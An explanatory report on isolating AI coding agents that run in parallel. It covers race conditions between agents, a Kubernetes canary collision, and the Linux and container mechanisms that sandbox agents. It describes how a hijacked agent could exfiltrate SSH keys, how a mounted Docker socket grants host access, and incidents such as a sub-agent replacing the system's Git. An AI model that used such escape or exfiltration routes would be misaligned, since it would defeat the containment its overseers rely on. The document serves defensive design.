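# Sandboxing and isolation of AI agents that run at the same time

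## What has to be kept apart when several agents run at once?

Sandboxing and isolation limit what a running AI agent can reach on a computer and keep agents that run at the same time from damaging one another's work. The techniques draw on the work of operating-system engineers, who found ways to confine programs that nobody fully trusts, and database engineers, who found ways to let many programs change the same records at once without corrupting them. Coding agents need both kinds of protection because they run commands on real machines and many developers now start several of them together.

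### The agent loop

In this report, an agent is a language model that an ordinary program, called the harness, runs in a loop so that it can read files, run commands and call services. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a text containing the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, which is an action such as editing a file or running a command. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends the full text back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting another tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the main product is often the code the agent has changed on the user's machine rather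 than the final message.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, follows the same pattern. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. It can use any command that its user could type, subject to permission settings that block some actions or hold them for approval. Unless someone restricts it, an agent can therefore reach roughly everything its user can.

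Whatever an agent reads goes into its context, the running text on which the model bases its next step. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoAgent* that a value stays there unchanged even if the file or setting it came from has since changed. The model may spend seconds or minutes on its next step, which gives a second agent plenty of time to change that file or setting.

### Why people run several at once

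Developers run several agents at once largely because a single agent can work on one request for many minutes, leaving them little to do meanwhile. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at a Microsoft research organisation who regularly run parallel sessions. The participants estimated that they spent 45.3% of their coding time with several AI sessions open, 48.6% with one and 6.1% with none. They usually ran three sessions at once, though one participant had handed small, separate issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. The researchers recruited people with long experience of working this way, so the figures describe enthusiasts rather than programmers in general. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* recommends three to five parallel sessions as the biggest available gain in productivity. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, the software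 developer Simon Willison (2025) was doubtful at first because he would still have to review all the code, so more agents would only put him further behind, but he found himself taking up the practice anyway.

People also run several agents so that each can specialise. In *How to use workshops with AI agents*, a guide from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, one agent writes the plan for a small web application and an agent from a different vendor writes the code. Splitting a task also helps with the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, because each agent starts with a fresh context.

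In the cases so far, a person starts the agents, but increasingly an agent starts others, called sub-agents. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) on 354 programming tasks, once with sub-agents allowed and once without. On the hardest tasks of the most demanding benchmark, Claude Code created an average of 134 sub-agents per task, with about 25 at once at the peak. The researchers then compared 131 pairs of runs in which the parallel version did better. They found that the gains came from sub-agents doing complementary parts of the work, trying rival solutions for the main agent to choose from, or independently checking the main agent's assumptions. In one case, eight sub-agents prepared and checked the surrounding files of a text-extraction package while the main agent wrote its core,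 and the job took 468 seconds instead of 734.

That result was atypical. Mean running time rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark that Li and colleagues measured. Parallel agents can save a developer's time when the tasks are independent, but running agents in parallel does not guarantee a speedup.

### What two agents on one machine share

Suppose a developer opens two terminal windows in the same project folder and starts an agent in each, one to fix the login page and one to add a search page. The two agents share nearly everything on the host (the machine and its operating system), because starting a second agent does not divide the host between them.

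Both agents share a file system, the part of the operating system that organizes stored data into named files and folders, so they see the same files. The project folder is usually also a repository, which means it keeps a history of earlier versions of its files, most often managed by a program called Git. A branch is a named line of development within that history. An ordinary working folder shows one branch at a time, so if the login agent switches branches, the files change for the search agent too.

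Both agents also share resources outside the project, including the folder for temporary files and the installed programs. In one run that Li and colleagues examined, a sub-agent replaced the system's copy of Git, and later commands in that run used the altered program without any sign that it had changed.

The agents share a set of processes, which are running programs. Each test run or trial web server that an agent starts runs as one or more processes. Both agents' commands normally run under the same user account, and the operating system lets one user's processes stop each other. An agent that cleans up by stopping every running web server will therefore stop the other agent's too.

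Agents running on the same machine share its network ports, the numbered addresses at which programs accept connections. Normally only one program can listen on a given port. Microsoft's *Running Multiple Instances of an Aspire AppHost Without Port Conflicts* (2026) explains that when agents test two copies of one application, both copies usually try to use the same port, and the one that starts later fails.

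Agents that run at the same time can block each other's access to a shared database. *Multi-Agent / Multi-Worktree Setup*, a guide for running several agents on the code of the open-source learning platform Kolibri, describes this problem. Kolibri keeps its data by default in one folder in the user's home directory, and agents that all use this folder block each other's access to the database. The guide tells developers to give every agent its own data folder and its own ports. This applies even to agents in separate Git worktrees, which are additional working directories with their own branches and files but a shared history, because the database is stored outside them.

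The two agents share credentials: passwords, access tokens and the key files the user needs to log in to other machines. Both agents can therefore reach the same outside systems, such as a company's production database or a cluster of cloud servers.

The agents also share the kernel, the core of the operating system, which carries out every program's file, process and network requests.

Context is the main thing that agents running at once do not share. An agent learns of another's actions only if it happens to look again or if some program passes the news on. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) sorts everything that agents read and write by who can see it. An agent's context is visible to that agent alone. The plan and the list of finished tasks belong to the orchestrator, the program that hands out work when several agents cooperate. Repositories, databases and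 web services are external, visible to every agent and often to outsiders. Mistakes in external systems are the hardest to undo. A file can be restored to an earlier version, but a deployment through another company's service takes effect at once, and the most anyone can do afterwards is take a further action to offset it. Claude Code's built-in undo restores files that the agent edited but cannot reverse changes to remote databases or deployments.

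### Containment and concurrency isolation

Agents that share resources need two kinds of isolation. Containment limits what an agent can reach, whatever it tries, while concurrency isolation keeps well-behaved agents from interfering with each other's work.

Even a single agent needs containment, because its model may misunderstand the task or follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file. A sandbox is any enforced limit on the files, processes and network addresses that a program can reach. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* argues that such a limit bounds the damage in advance, instead of relying on the agent to behave as intended. One common form is a container, a group of processes that has its own view of files, processes and network but still uses the host's kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, separated from the host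 by the processor's virtualization hardware.

A sandbox may cover only some of an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* explains that the lightest option in Claude Code restricts shell commands, while the agent's built-in file tools and any added tool servers still run directly on the host. Bolin notes a similar limit in Codex, whose sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex supplies but not to tools from outside servers.

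Containment can stop an attack described in Anthropic's documentation, but concurrency isolation cannot. An attacker gains control of an agent, which then reads the user's SSH keys, the files that log the user in to other machines, and sends them out over the network. A sandbox that blocks unknown network addresses stops the transfer. Anthropic adds that the sandbox must also limit file access, because an agent free to alter system files could use them to regain network access. Separating the agent from the others would not prevent the leak, because an agent in its own worktree could still send out the keys without touching any file that another agent needed.

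An incident from the study by Li and colleagues shows the reverse. Claude Code was rebuilding a small command-line program and had assigned Markdown output to one sub-agent and JSON output to another. Each chose /tmp/t1 as the scratch folder for its test files, deleting any existing folder at that path and creating a new one. The JSON sub-agent did this after the Markdown sub-agent had put its files there, and the Markdown sub-agent continued testing, unaware that it was using the wrong files. The host was never in danger, and a sandbox around the whole run would have allowed every command, because both sub-agents were entitled to use the temporary folder.

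This is a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which concurrent actions take effect. If the Markdown sub-agent had finished its tests before the other began, nothing would have gone wrong. The clash could also have been prevented by giving each agent its own scratch folder, or by using a lock, a marker that gives one agent the exclusive right to a file or task until the lock is released. Other errors of this kind include the lost update, in which one agent's change silently overwrites another's, and the stale read, in which an agent relies on a value that has since changed.

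The two problems also call for different tests. An engineer can test containment by watching one agent and checking whether any action crosses the permitted boundary. Watching one agent doesn't reveal concurrency errors, because each agent's record may be faultless while the combination of their work is faulty. Mraz and colleagues give the example of a team of agents that restructures a program. Every agent completes its part, but the combined code fails its tests, and in their view a better model would not have prevented this. A more careful model might well leave the SSH keys alone, but it cannot account for another agent's change if it cannot see that change.

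Mraz and colleagues use the word "isolation" explicitly "in the database sense", as opposed to sandboxing for security, but product documentation uses it for either. Anthropic describes starting a session in an isolated worktree in its tips, and writes more exactly on its worktrees page that worktrees isolate file edits. An agent in a worktree can still read the user's keys, open network connections and stop other processes, unless a sandbox prevents it.

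### Where the boundary goes

A container can protect the host from agents and agents from each other, depending on where a developer puts it. One container around two agents protects the host but lets the agents interfere with each other. Giving each agent its own container also separates their scratch folders, installed programs and ports. However, their work still has to come together in a shared repository or live service, where the concurrency problem returns.

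Canonical's guide combines the layers by running both agents in one container and giving each its own worktree. It turns off the agents' own permission prompts on the grounds that the container limits what they can do. That argument is reasonable for the rest of the developer's machine, but less so for the project folder, which the container shares with the host, and for the accounts the agents log in with. The agents also still share a temporary folder and a set of ports because they run in the same container.

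Developers can avoid concurrency errors altogether by running one agent at a time, at the price of the parallel work they wanted. The methods that keep several agents running are these:

- Containers and microVMs put a boundary around one or more agents and restrict what crosses it.
- Ownership assigns each file or folder to a single agent, and only that agent may change it.
- Locks let any agent work on a shared file or task, but only one at a time.
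- Private copies give each agent its own version of the files, and someone merges the versions at the end.
- Runtime repair lets the agents work on the same live state while a supervising program watches for conflicts and has the affected agent correct its work.

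## How do agents that make no mistake interfere with one another?

Database and operating-system engineers have long known three ways that programs that each work correctly can spoil one another's results: the lost update, the stale read and the check-then-act error. The clock times in the timelines below are invented.

### Lost updates

A lost update happens when two agents change the same file. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, gives the example of utils.py, a file of helper functions that other parts of a program use. One agent speeds up a function in the file while another fixes a bug in a different function.

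| Time | Optimising agent | Bug-fixing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads utils.py | |
| 10:01 | | Reads the same version |
| 10:03 | Writes the file back with the faster function | |
| 10:04 | | Writes the file back with its bug fix and the old, slow function |

The last write is based on the version of the file that the bug-fixing agent read at 10:01, so it overwrites the faster function. Neither agent gets an error message. The two changes were compatible, and the file would have kept both if the bug-fixing agent had started from the 10:03 version.

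The loss depends partly on the editing tool. A tool that replaces the whole file puts old text back, while one that finds and replaces a single passage in the current file would have kept both changes here. The second tool would not have helped in the next case, where the agents edit different files.

### Stale reads

In Yang and colleagues' main example, one agent is writing a new feature in main.py that calls the function f_A from utils.py. Another agent is tidying up utils.py and renames the function to func_A.

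| Time | Feature agent | Renaming agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Reads utils.py and finds f_A | |
| 10:01 | Starts working out main.py | Reads utils.py |
| 10:02 | | Renames f_A to func_A |
| 10:04 | Writes main.py, which calls f_A | |

The new code calls a function that no longer exists. The renaming agent could have searched the whole project for calls to f_A and still missed this one, because the feature agent had not written it yet. The two tasks would cause no trouble if they ran one after the other. If the feature agent goes first, the renaming agent finds the call and updates it, and if the renaming agent goes first, the feature agent reads the new name.

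A missing function produces an error when the program loads. Yang and colleagues also describe a case that is harder to notice. One agent reads service addresses from a configuration file and writes code to contact them. Meanwhile, another agent changes the addresses to match new infrastructure. The first agent's code is valid, but it contacts the old addresses.

Messages between agents can go stale in the same way. Yang and colleagues count a mailbox as shared state, like a file, because other agents can write to it. Suppose one agent sends everyone a plan and a second sends a correction, but a third has already begun to carry out the original. More communication therefore helps only if it arrives before the recipient acts.

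### Check-then-act errors

In a check-then-act error, also called a time-of-check to time-of-use error, an agent confirms that a condition holds and then does something that is safe only while it holds. Suppose one agent is working on a project's login page and another on its search page, and both need the project's only test server.

| Time | Login agent | Search agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Checks the server and finds it free | |
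| 10:01 | | Checks the server and finds it free |
| 10:02 | Installs its version and starts testing | |
| 10:03 | | Installs its own version over it |
| 10:04 | Continues testing, now on the search agent's code | |

Both checks were correct when they were made. This is a kind of stale read in which the outdated value is a condition for going ahead. Ordinary software usually prevents this by making the check and the action a single indivisible step, such as a command that reserves the server if it is free and fails if it is not. By default, an agent tends to check in one tool call and act in another, with the model reasoning in between.

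### Why slow reasoning makes conflicts more likely

Yang and colleagues say agents differ from ordinary programs mainly because they pause while the model reasons. The reasoning takes seconds or minutes, while a simple tool call takes milliseconds.

A simple formula shows how much the pause matters. Let λ be the average rate at which others write to things the agent has read, and let T be the time between reading and acting. If the writes arrive independently and at a steady rate, the probability that at least one of them falls within that time is

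P = 1 − e^(−λT)

where e is the constant 2.718. To derive it, divide the window T into n short slices. Each slice has a probability of about λT/n of containing a write, so the probability that all of them stay clear is (1 − λT/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT), and subtracting it from 1 gives the probability of at least one write.

Suppose others make one such write every ten minutes, so λ is 0.1 per minute. An agent that takes three minutes between reading and acting has a λT of 0.3 and a P of about 26%. An ordinary program that reads and acts within 50 milliseconds has a P of about 0.008%, about 3,000 times lower.

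These figures are illustrative, and the assumption that writes are independent is often wrong. An agent that renames a function may change twenty files in one minute and then none for half an hour. When writes come in bursts, fewer windows contain a write than the formula predicts for the same average rate, though a window with one write may contain many.

The rate λ grows with the number of agents working on the same material. With five other agents, each making one relevant write every ten minutes, the probability over the three-minute window is 78%. The rate also grows with the amount an agent reads, and Lyu and colleagues observe that agents often search entire repositories before they change anything. A faster model reduces T. In the original example, cutting T from three minutes to 90 seconds lowers the probability from 26% to 14%.

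Yang and colleagues claim that the probability of conflict approaches 1 as agents are added, however good the model is. Under the formula, this is true if each new agent writes to things the others have read. If the agents work on unrelated material, λ stays close to zero however many there are, and Yang and colleagues accept that the risk is lower when agents have separate inputs.

A write within the window may also be harmless. Lyu and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds a line to a log file another agent has scanned, where nothing in the other agent's plan depends on the new line. P is therefore the probability that something the agent read has changed, which is higher than the probability of a wrong result.

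### A collision on a live cluster

Lyu and colleagues recorded a complete case on a running cluster managed by Kubernetes, a system that runs containers on one or more machines. Kubernetes starts the containers of each service from an image, a packaged copy of the program. A record called a deployment specifies which image to use and how many copies to run.

The researchers took a task from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark of faults in live services. A faulty update had left three deployments (geo, profile and reservation) with the wrong image, and a repair agent had to find all of them and restore the right image.

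A second agent had to prepare a canary release for geo. A canary is a separate copy of a service that receives a small share of live traffic, so that any fault affects few users. The agent's instructions were to check which image geo was using and create a deployment called geo-canary with that image. The new deployment would run no copies until the next release window.

| Seconds | Step | What the agent then relies on |
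|---|---|---|
| Start | Repair agent lists the deployments | Three deployments have the wrong image |
| 4.5 | Canary agent reads geo's image, which is still the bad one | This is the image to copy |
| 6.1 | Canary agent creates geo-canary with that image | The canary matches geo |
| 8.2 | Repair agent restores the image of all three deployments | The incident is over |

Lyu and colleagues put the repair at 8.2 seconds in their timeline and at 15.7 seconds when they later replay the case, but the steps come in the same order in both.

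Both agents reported success, but the cluster ended up with a canary on an image already known to be bad. No alarm went off because the canary was not yet running any copies. The fault would have appeared only when the canary received live traffic during the release window.

Database engineers judge such outcomes by serializability, the guarantee that a concurrent run ends as if the participants had run one after another in some order. Two orders are possible here. If the repair agent runs first, the canary agent copies the repaired image. If the canary agent runs first, the repair agent finds and repairs four deployments with the wrong image. The canary has the right image in both cases, so the actual result matches neither.

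In the timeline, the repair agent listed the deployments before the canary existed, and the canary agent read geo's image before the repair. If the agents had run one after the other, the second would have seen the first one's change, so neither order matches what happened.

The conflict came through the agents' read sets (everything each had read). Their write sets (everything each had changed during its task) did not overlap, because the repair agent altered existing deployments and the canary agent only created a new one.

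Lyu and colleagues conclude that neither agent reasoned badly and that a stronger model would have acted no differently. That conclusion is weaker for the repair agent, which saw geo-canary in the list during its closing check and decided that the new deployment lay outside the incident. A more suspicious agent might have checked which image the canary was using. The canary agent had no such clue, because its reading was correct when it made it and it received no notice of the later change. The protocol that Lyu and colleagues propose provides that notice.

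This was one of ten pairs of tasks the researchers tested. Five pairs were based on AIOpsLab and five on WorkBench, a simulated office. They ran each pair ten times with both agents working at once and no coordination. Only 13% of the runs ended in a state that passed their checks for one of the two serial orders. The same model did far better on the same tasks when the agents took turns, which is good evidence that the overlap caused the failures.

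Tasks in the two benchmarks are independent, so the researchers wrote the second task in each pair to conflict with the first. The figure therefore does not measure how often agents collide in ordinary work.

### Do concurrency errors explain most multi-agent failures?

Yang and colleagues make a broader claim. They argue that many failures of multi-agent systems that researchers attribute to poor coordination or communication are really concurrency errors. They support this with figures from two earlier studies:

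| Failure | Study | Share cited | Cause that Yang and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-agent misalignment | MAST | 36.9% | Stale reads and inconsistent state |
| Premature submission | Silo-Bench | 37.2% | No point at which agents wait for each other |
| Consensus failure | Silo-Bench | 29.9% | Conflicting states held at the same time |

The shares come from the studies, but the proposed causes are an interpretation that neither study tested.

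MAST is a classification of failures from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They examined more than 200 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds. Six of these make up inter-agent misalignment:

- restarting a conversation
- failing to ask for clarification
- drifting away from the task
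- withholding information
- ignoring another agent's input
- acting against one's own stated reasoning

None of the six kinds is defined as a race condition, a stale read or a lost update. A stale read could cause some cases, for instance if an agent seems to ignore a message because it acted before the message arrived. But an agent can act against its own reasoning even when no other agent is running. Lyu and colleagues also cite this category and describe it as including agents that act on the same resource unaware of each other, but none of the six kinds fits that description.

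Races are also unlikely in some of the frameworks. MetaGPT passes work along an assembly line of roles, and ChatDev moves through phases such as design, coding and testing. Agents that take turns can still misunderstand each other, but they rarely overwrite each other's work. Races are more likely in HyperAgent, which runs some of its agents in parallel.

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fits the concurrency explanation even less well. It divided the data for 30 algorithmic problems among 2 to 100 agents, which had to exchange information until all of them gave the correct answer. For example, each agent might hold part of a list of numbers, and the group would have to find the largest. The study tested three open models: DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B.

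The data in this experiment never changed. Agents worked in rounds, and what they sent in one round became visible at the start of the next. An agent could therefore have incomplete information, but its own share of the data could not go out of date. Such separate inputs lower the concurrency risk by the position paper's criterion.

In a premature submission, an agent answers before it has heard from enough of the others. One agent in a group of 100 submitted after contacting only 28, and gave 208 when the answer was 114. The agent made a mistake in deciding that it had enough data, since it had up to 100 rounds to collect the rest. Concurrency is also a possible explanation, because a rule that made every agent wait for the others would have prevented the error.

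A consensus failure means the agents submitted different answers. In one run, 100 agents gave 12 different answers, though 86 of the agents gave the same number. Missing data or bad arithmetic can produce that result just as easily as conflicting writes.

The experiment did permit lost updates in a third of its configurations, where agents communicated through shared files and one agent's write could replace another's earlier write to the same file. If overwriting were a leading cause of failure, these configurations should have had the lowest success rates. They did for DeepSeek-V3.1, which succeeded 31.5% of the time with shared files, compared with 40.4% when agents broadcast messages to everyone and 38.9% when they wrote to each other directly. For the other two models, however, shared files gave better results than broadcasting. The comparison is rough because the three methods differ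 in more than the risk of overwriting.

Yang and colleagues also add the two Silo-Bench shares together and report the sum, 67.1%, as a share of failures. This is wrong because both are shares of all 301 analyzed runs, including 153 that succeeded, and because the sum counts the 67 runs with both problems twice. Counting each run once gives 135 runs, or 45% of the total. As a share of the 148 failed runs, the figure is between 61% and 91%, depending on how many runs with a premature submission still succeeded. The two labels may cover more of the failures than the reported 67.1%, but that does not make those failures concurrency errors.

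Both research teams favour other explanations. Cemri and colleagues blame the way people design teams of agents. Their largest category of failure, at 41.8%, is specification issues, which include agents disobeying the task, repeating steps and not knowing when to stop. Changes to role descriptions and team structure improved ChatDev's results by up to 15.6%, which gives this explanation some experimental support, though the researchers judged such fixes insufficient.

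Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to poor reasoning. Their agents exchanged information readily and often organised themselves sensibly, for example by sending all partial results to one agent, but then failed to combine what they had received. In 28.6% of the runs, an agent had all the data and still calculated the wrong answer. *Silo-Bench* shares three authors with the position paper, which presents the benchmark's failures as evidence for a different cause.

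*ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark built from failures of multi-agent systems, addresses the poor-communication explanation. It attributes misalignment to agents failing to track what the others know, intend and are responsible for. It also notes that agents often fail to combine information even after exchanging it successfully.

These explanations can apply to the same failure. In the utils.py example, a stale read caused the failure, but a planner could have prevented it by scheduling the renaming before the new feature, or the renaming agent could have prevented it by announcing the new name. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows a failure to have several labels because its causes can interact.

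Yang and colleagues concede that the usual benchmark success rates cannot show whether an agent lacked ability or acted on outdated information, and they call for tests that vary how much agents compete for the same resources. A simpler check is to rerun a failed job several times with the agents in parallel and several times with one agent at a time. If it fails only in the parallel runs, concurrency is the likely cause. An agent that miscalculates from complete data will probably do so in both.

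## What does a container separate, and what does it leave shared?

In the examples so far, agents interfered with each other through things they shared, such as a scratch folder, a test server or a cluster. Containers put some of these out of reach. An engine such as Docker, a widely used program for running containers, builds a container from several Linux kernel features, each of which hides or limits something different.

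### How Linux builds a container

A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a resource that all processes on the machine would otherwise share. Four kinds of namespace matter most for agents.

A mount namespace determines which folders are visible to a process and where they appear. Mounting a folder attaches it at some point in the folder tree. In a container, the path /tmp normally leads to the container's own temporary folder, so two agents in separate containers can both use /tmp/t1 without accessing each other's files. The user's home folder, with its SSH keys, does not appear unless someone mounts it. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends mounting only the folders an agent needs and making them read-only where possible.

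A process namespace has its own list of running processes. A process inside it cannot see or stop a process outside it, but the host can still see everything that runs in the container.

A network namespace has its own addresses and ports, so agents in two containers can each run a web server on port 8080. It can also have no outside connection. In the strictest set-up Anthropic describes, the container can reach the outside only through a Unix socket, a special file that programs on the same machine use to exchange data. The socket leads to a proxy on the host, which forwards requests to approved domains and can log them.

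A user namespace translates account numbers between the container and the host, so a process can be root (the administrator account) inside the container while the host treats it as an ordinary user. Docker needs extra configuration to do this. Anthropic lists the setup as a further precaution that limits the damage if a process escapes. User namespaces also let a program without administrator rights build a sandbox.

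A container uses namespaces to control what a process can see and control groups to limit how much of the machine's resources it can use. Anthropic's sample configuration gives a container 2 GB of memory, two processor cores and at most 100 processes. The process limit stops a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself. Without a memory limit, one agent's test suite can use up the memory that agents in other containers need.

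Other features restrict what a process may ask the kernel to do. Linux divides root's powers into capabilities, such as the right to change network settings, and a container engine can remove them one by one. Anthropic's sample configuration drops all of them. It also sets a flag that stops a process from gaining new privileges by starting a program that runs with the rights of the file's owner.

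A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file or start a process. A system-call filter, known on Linux as seccomp, rejects certain kinds of request. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 of the several hundred system calls. The filter cannot read the file name in a request, so it cannot allow writes to one folder and forbid them in another.

Security modules can make that distinction. With Landlock, a program gives up access to everything except a list of folders, and the restriction also applies to every process the program starts. AppArmor, which Ubuntu uses, applies rules an administrator has written for particular programs. Under either module, a process can still see a forbidden file but gets an error when it tries to use the file.

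### One file write, from command to kernel

Claude Code's optional sandbox for shell commands shows how some of these features work together. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a small program that starts a command in new namespaces. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes the sandbox's settings. Suppose an agent working in a project folder tries to add a line to .bashrc, a file in the user's home folder whose commands run whenever the user opens a terminal.

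1. The model requests a tool call containing the shell command.
2. Claude Code compares the text of the command with its permission rules. In the sandbox's auto-allow mode, it lets most commands go ahead without asking the user.
3. Claude Code starts the command through bubblewrap. In the new mount namespace, the project folder is writable and nearly everything else is read-only.
4. The shell makes a system call to open .bashrc for writing.
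5. The system-call filter, if the user has installed it, lets the call through, because its job here is only to block Unix sockets.
6. The kernel looks up the path in the command's own mount namespace, finds that the file is on a read-only mount and returns an error. Claude Code passes the error back to the model.

If the file had been in the project folder, the kernel would then have checked the file's ordinary permissions and the rules of any active security module. A refusal at any stage stops the write.

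The check in step 2 covers only the text of the command, so it would miss a test script that edits .bashrc as a side effect. The kernel still blocks the write because the script inherits the same namespaces.

After a refusal, the agent can ask to run the failed command again outside the sandbox. This normally needs the user's approval, and an administrator can turn the option off. The default rules are also much looser for reading than for writing. A sandboxed command can read almost the whole disk, including SSH keys and cloud passwords, until the user blocks the folders that hold them.

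Sandboxes need to treat Git specially because worktrees keep their shared history outside the agent's working folder. Claude Code's sandbox lets an agent in a worktree write to the shared history so that it can commit, but protects the repository's settings and its hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Two sandboxed agents in separate worktrees can thus write to the same history. Codex instead makes the whole history folder read-only, even when that folder is outside the worktree, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This protects the history but blocks an ordinary commit from inside the sandbox.

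### The agent that killed its own shell

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 16 agents, each in its own Docker container, wrote a compiler together. A short script restarted each agent whenever it finished a task, in a loop meant to run forever. One agent accidentally ran `pkill -9 bash`, which killed the agent and ended its loop.

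Bash is the program that runs typed commands and scripts on most Linux systems. The command `pkill -9 bash` makes the kernel end every process named bash immediately, before it can clean up. The restarting script was itself a bash process, so the command ended it too, and nothing was left to start the agent again.

Carlini mentions no harm to other agents. Docker gives each container its own process namespace by default, so the command would not have found the shells in the other 15 containers.

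If all 16 agents had instead run on a shared host under the developer's account, the command would have ended all 16 loops, any shells in which agents were building or testing code, and the developer's own open terminals. Only shells belonging to other accounts would have kept running, and if the agent had been running as root, the command would have ended those too. Files already on the disk would have remained, but someone would have had to restart every agent by hand.

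The process namespace limited the damage but did not protect anything inside the container. In Canonical's arrangement, where two agents share one container, the same command could have stopped both. The loop would have survived if the script had been outside the container. Anthropic moved the agent loop of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, out of a virtual machine for a different reason. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that while the loop ran inside the virtual machine, the whole product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Only code execution stayed inside.

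Claude Code's command sandbox also hides other processes. It uses bubblewrap to give each command a fresh copy of /proc, the folder where Linux lists running processes. Bubblewrap cannot create that copy in a container without special privileges. A weaker setting reuses the container's own /proc, but Anthropic warns that sandboxed commands can then see information about the container's other processes.

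### Four levels of separation

Developers can choose among four main kinds of boundary. The most important difference for containment is which kernel receives the agent's system calls, because a flaw in that kernel may let a hostile program escape.

| Level | Kernel that receives the system calls | What a hostile program must defeat to reach the host |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around commands (bubblewrap, Seatbelt) | The host's | The sandbox's rules or the host's kernel |
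| Ordinary container | The host's | The container's restrictions or the host's kernel |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | gVisor, which handles most calls itself | gVisor, and then the host's kernel through limited access |
| MicroVM | The virtual machine's own | The software that runs the virtual machine |

A command sandbox runs commands on the user's real machine but restricts what they can access. Bubblewrap does this on Linux with namespaces, and Apple's Seatbelt framework does it on a Mac by checking each process against a list of rules. Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime applies the same restrictions to a whole program. Starting Claude Code through it extends the limits to the built-in file tools and added tool servers, which the ordinary command sandbox doesn't cover.

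A container starts with a packaged file system and is given access to the host where someone requests it. On Linux, its system calls go to the host's kernel, as a command sandbox's do. On a Mac or Windows computer, Docker runs its containers in a Linux virtual machine, so they share the virtual machine's kernel.

Anthropic rates the Sandbox Runtime's isolation as "good" and says a container's isolation depends on its setup. This difference reflects default settings more than technology. A container with no network, no capabilities and a read-only file system is hard to escape, while one with the user's home folder mounted exposes nearly everything an attacker would want to steal.

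gVisor puts a program between the container and the host's kernel. This program runs as an ordinary process, outside the kernel, and carries out most system calls itself. Malicious code would have to find a flaw in gVisor first, and even then would have only limited access to the real kernel. Docker can use gVisor in place of its normal method of starting containers, so developers do not have to rewrite their images.

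Breaking a microVM's own kernel does not directly compromise the host. An attacker can still reach the host through a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, or in the code that imitates disks, network cards and other devices. Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, leaves out most of these imitation devices so that there is less to attack. Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines "excellent" when set up correctly, and notes that a virtual machine is not automatically safer than gVisor.

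### What agents in separate containers still share

Mounted folders are the most obvious channel between sandboxes. Docker's *Architecture* explains that Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each agent in a microVM, normally gives the agent direct access to the project folder on the host. A change on either side appears on the other immediately, without copying. Two agents whose sandboxes mount the same folder can therefore have the same lost updates and stale reads as two agents running directly on the host.

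Docker also has a clone mode, which mounts the original repository read-only and gives the agent a private copy to work in. Carlini's agents worked on private copies too, but sent finished changes to one shared repository mounted in every container. Claude Cowork lets users choose between read-only access, full access and access without deletion, though an agent that can't delete a file may still overwrite it. Read-only access can still expose secrets, because projects often contain files with passwords or access keys.

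Sharing the container engine's control socket with a container is more dangerous than sharing a folder. Docker's engine is a background program that normally runs as root on the host and accepts commands through a Unix socket. Developers sometimes mount this socket in an agent's container so the agent can build and start its own containers. The agent can then use the engine to start a container with the host's entire disk mounted, which is why Anthropic says access to the socket amounts to access to the host.

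The socket also removes the separation between agents. Two agents with access to it see the same list of containers, so if one cleans up by stopping every container in the list, it also stops the other's, much as the pkill command ended every visible shell. Docker Sandboxes avoids this problem by running a separate engine in each microVM. In a guest article on Docker's site, a user found that the agent was root inside the microVM and had full control of that engine. The user concluded that the design was right because the agent's commands go to an engine that has no record of the host's containers.

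Package caches are folders of downloaded libraries that developers mount in several containers to avoid repeated downloads. If the cache is writable, one agent can empty it while another is installing from it, or alter a library that the other then uses. Docker Sandboxes keeps packages and images separately in each sandbox, which takes more disk space. Several sandboxes do share a store of agent skills (reusable instructions for agents), which they mount from the host, read-only by default.

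Two containers that use the same access token look like the same user to an outside service. A proxy can keep the token away from the agents. In Docker's version, the agent sees a placeholder, and a program on the host replaces it with the real token after the request has left the microVM. The agent cannot leak the real token, but it can still do anything the token permits on an approved service. Two agents behind such a proxy can push to the same repository or change the same database.

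Setting up a sandboxed agent can also expose credentials. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherit the environment variables of the program that started them, including any passwords stored there. On the development platform GitLab, the setup script for an agent job runs outside the sandbox with the access token of the person who started the job. Anyone else who can edit the project's configuration file can change what that script does.

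Separate containers often also share network services. If two agents are allowed to contact the same database or cluster, their containers do nothing to coordinate what they do there. Running each agent in its own microVM would not have changed the outcome of the Kubernetes collision, because both agents acted through the cluster's own interface. Anthropic now treats a list of approved domains as permission to use every function available through them, though it first thought of the list only as a set of destinations.

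Tool servers can create a similar link between agents. Docker Sandboxes connects agents to outside tools through a gateway on the host, and some of these tools also run on the host. Agents in separate microVMs can therefore reach the same files or accounts through these tools.

### What current products use

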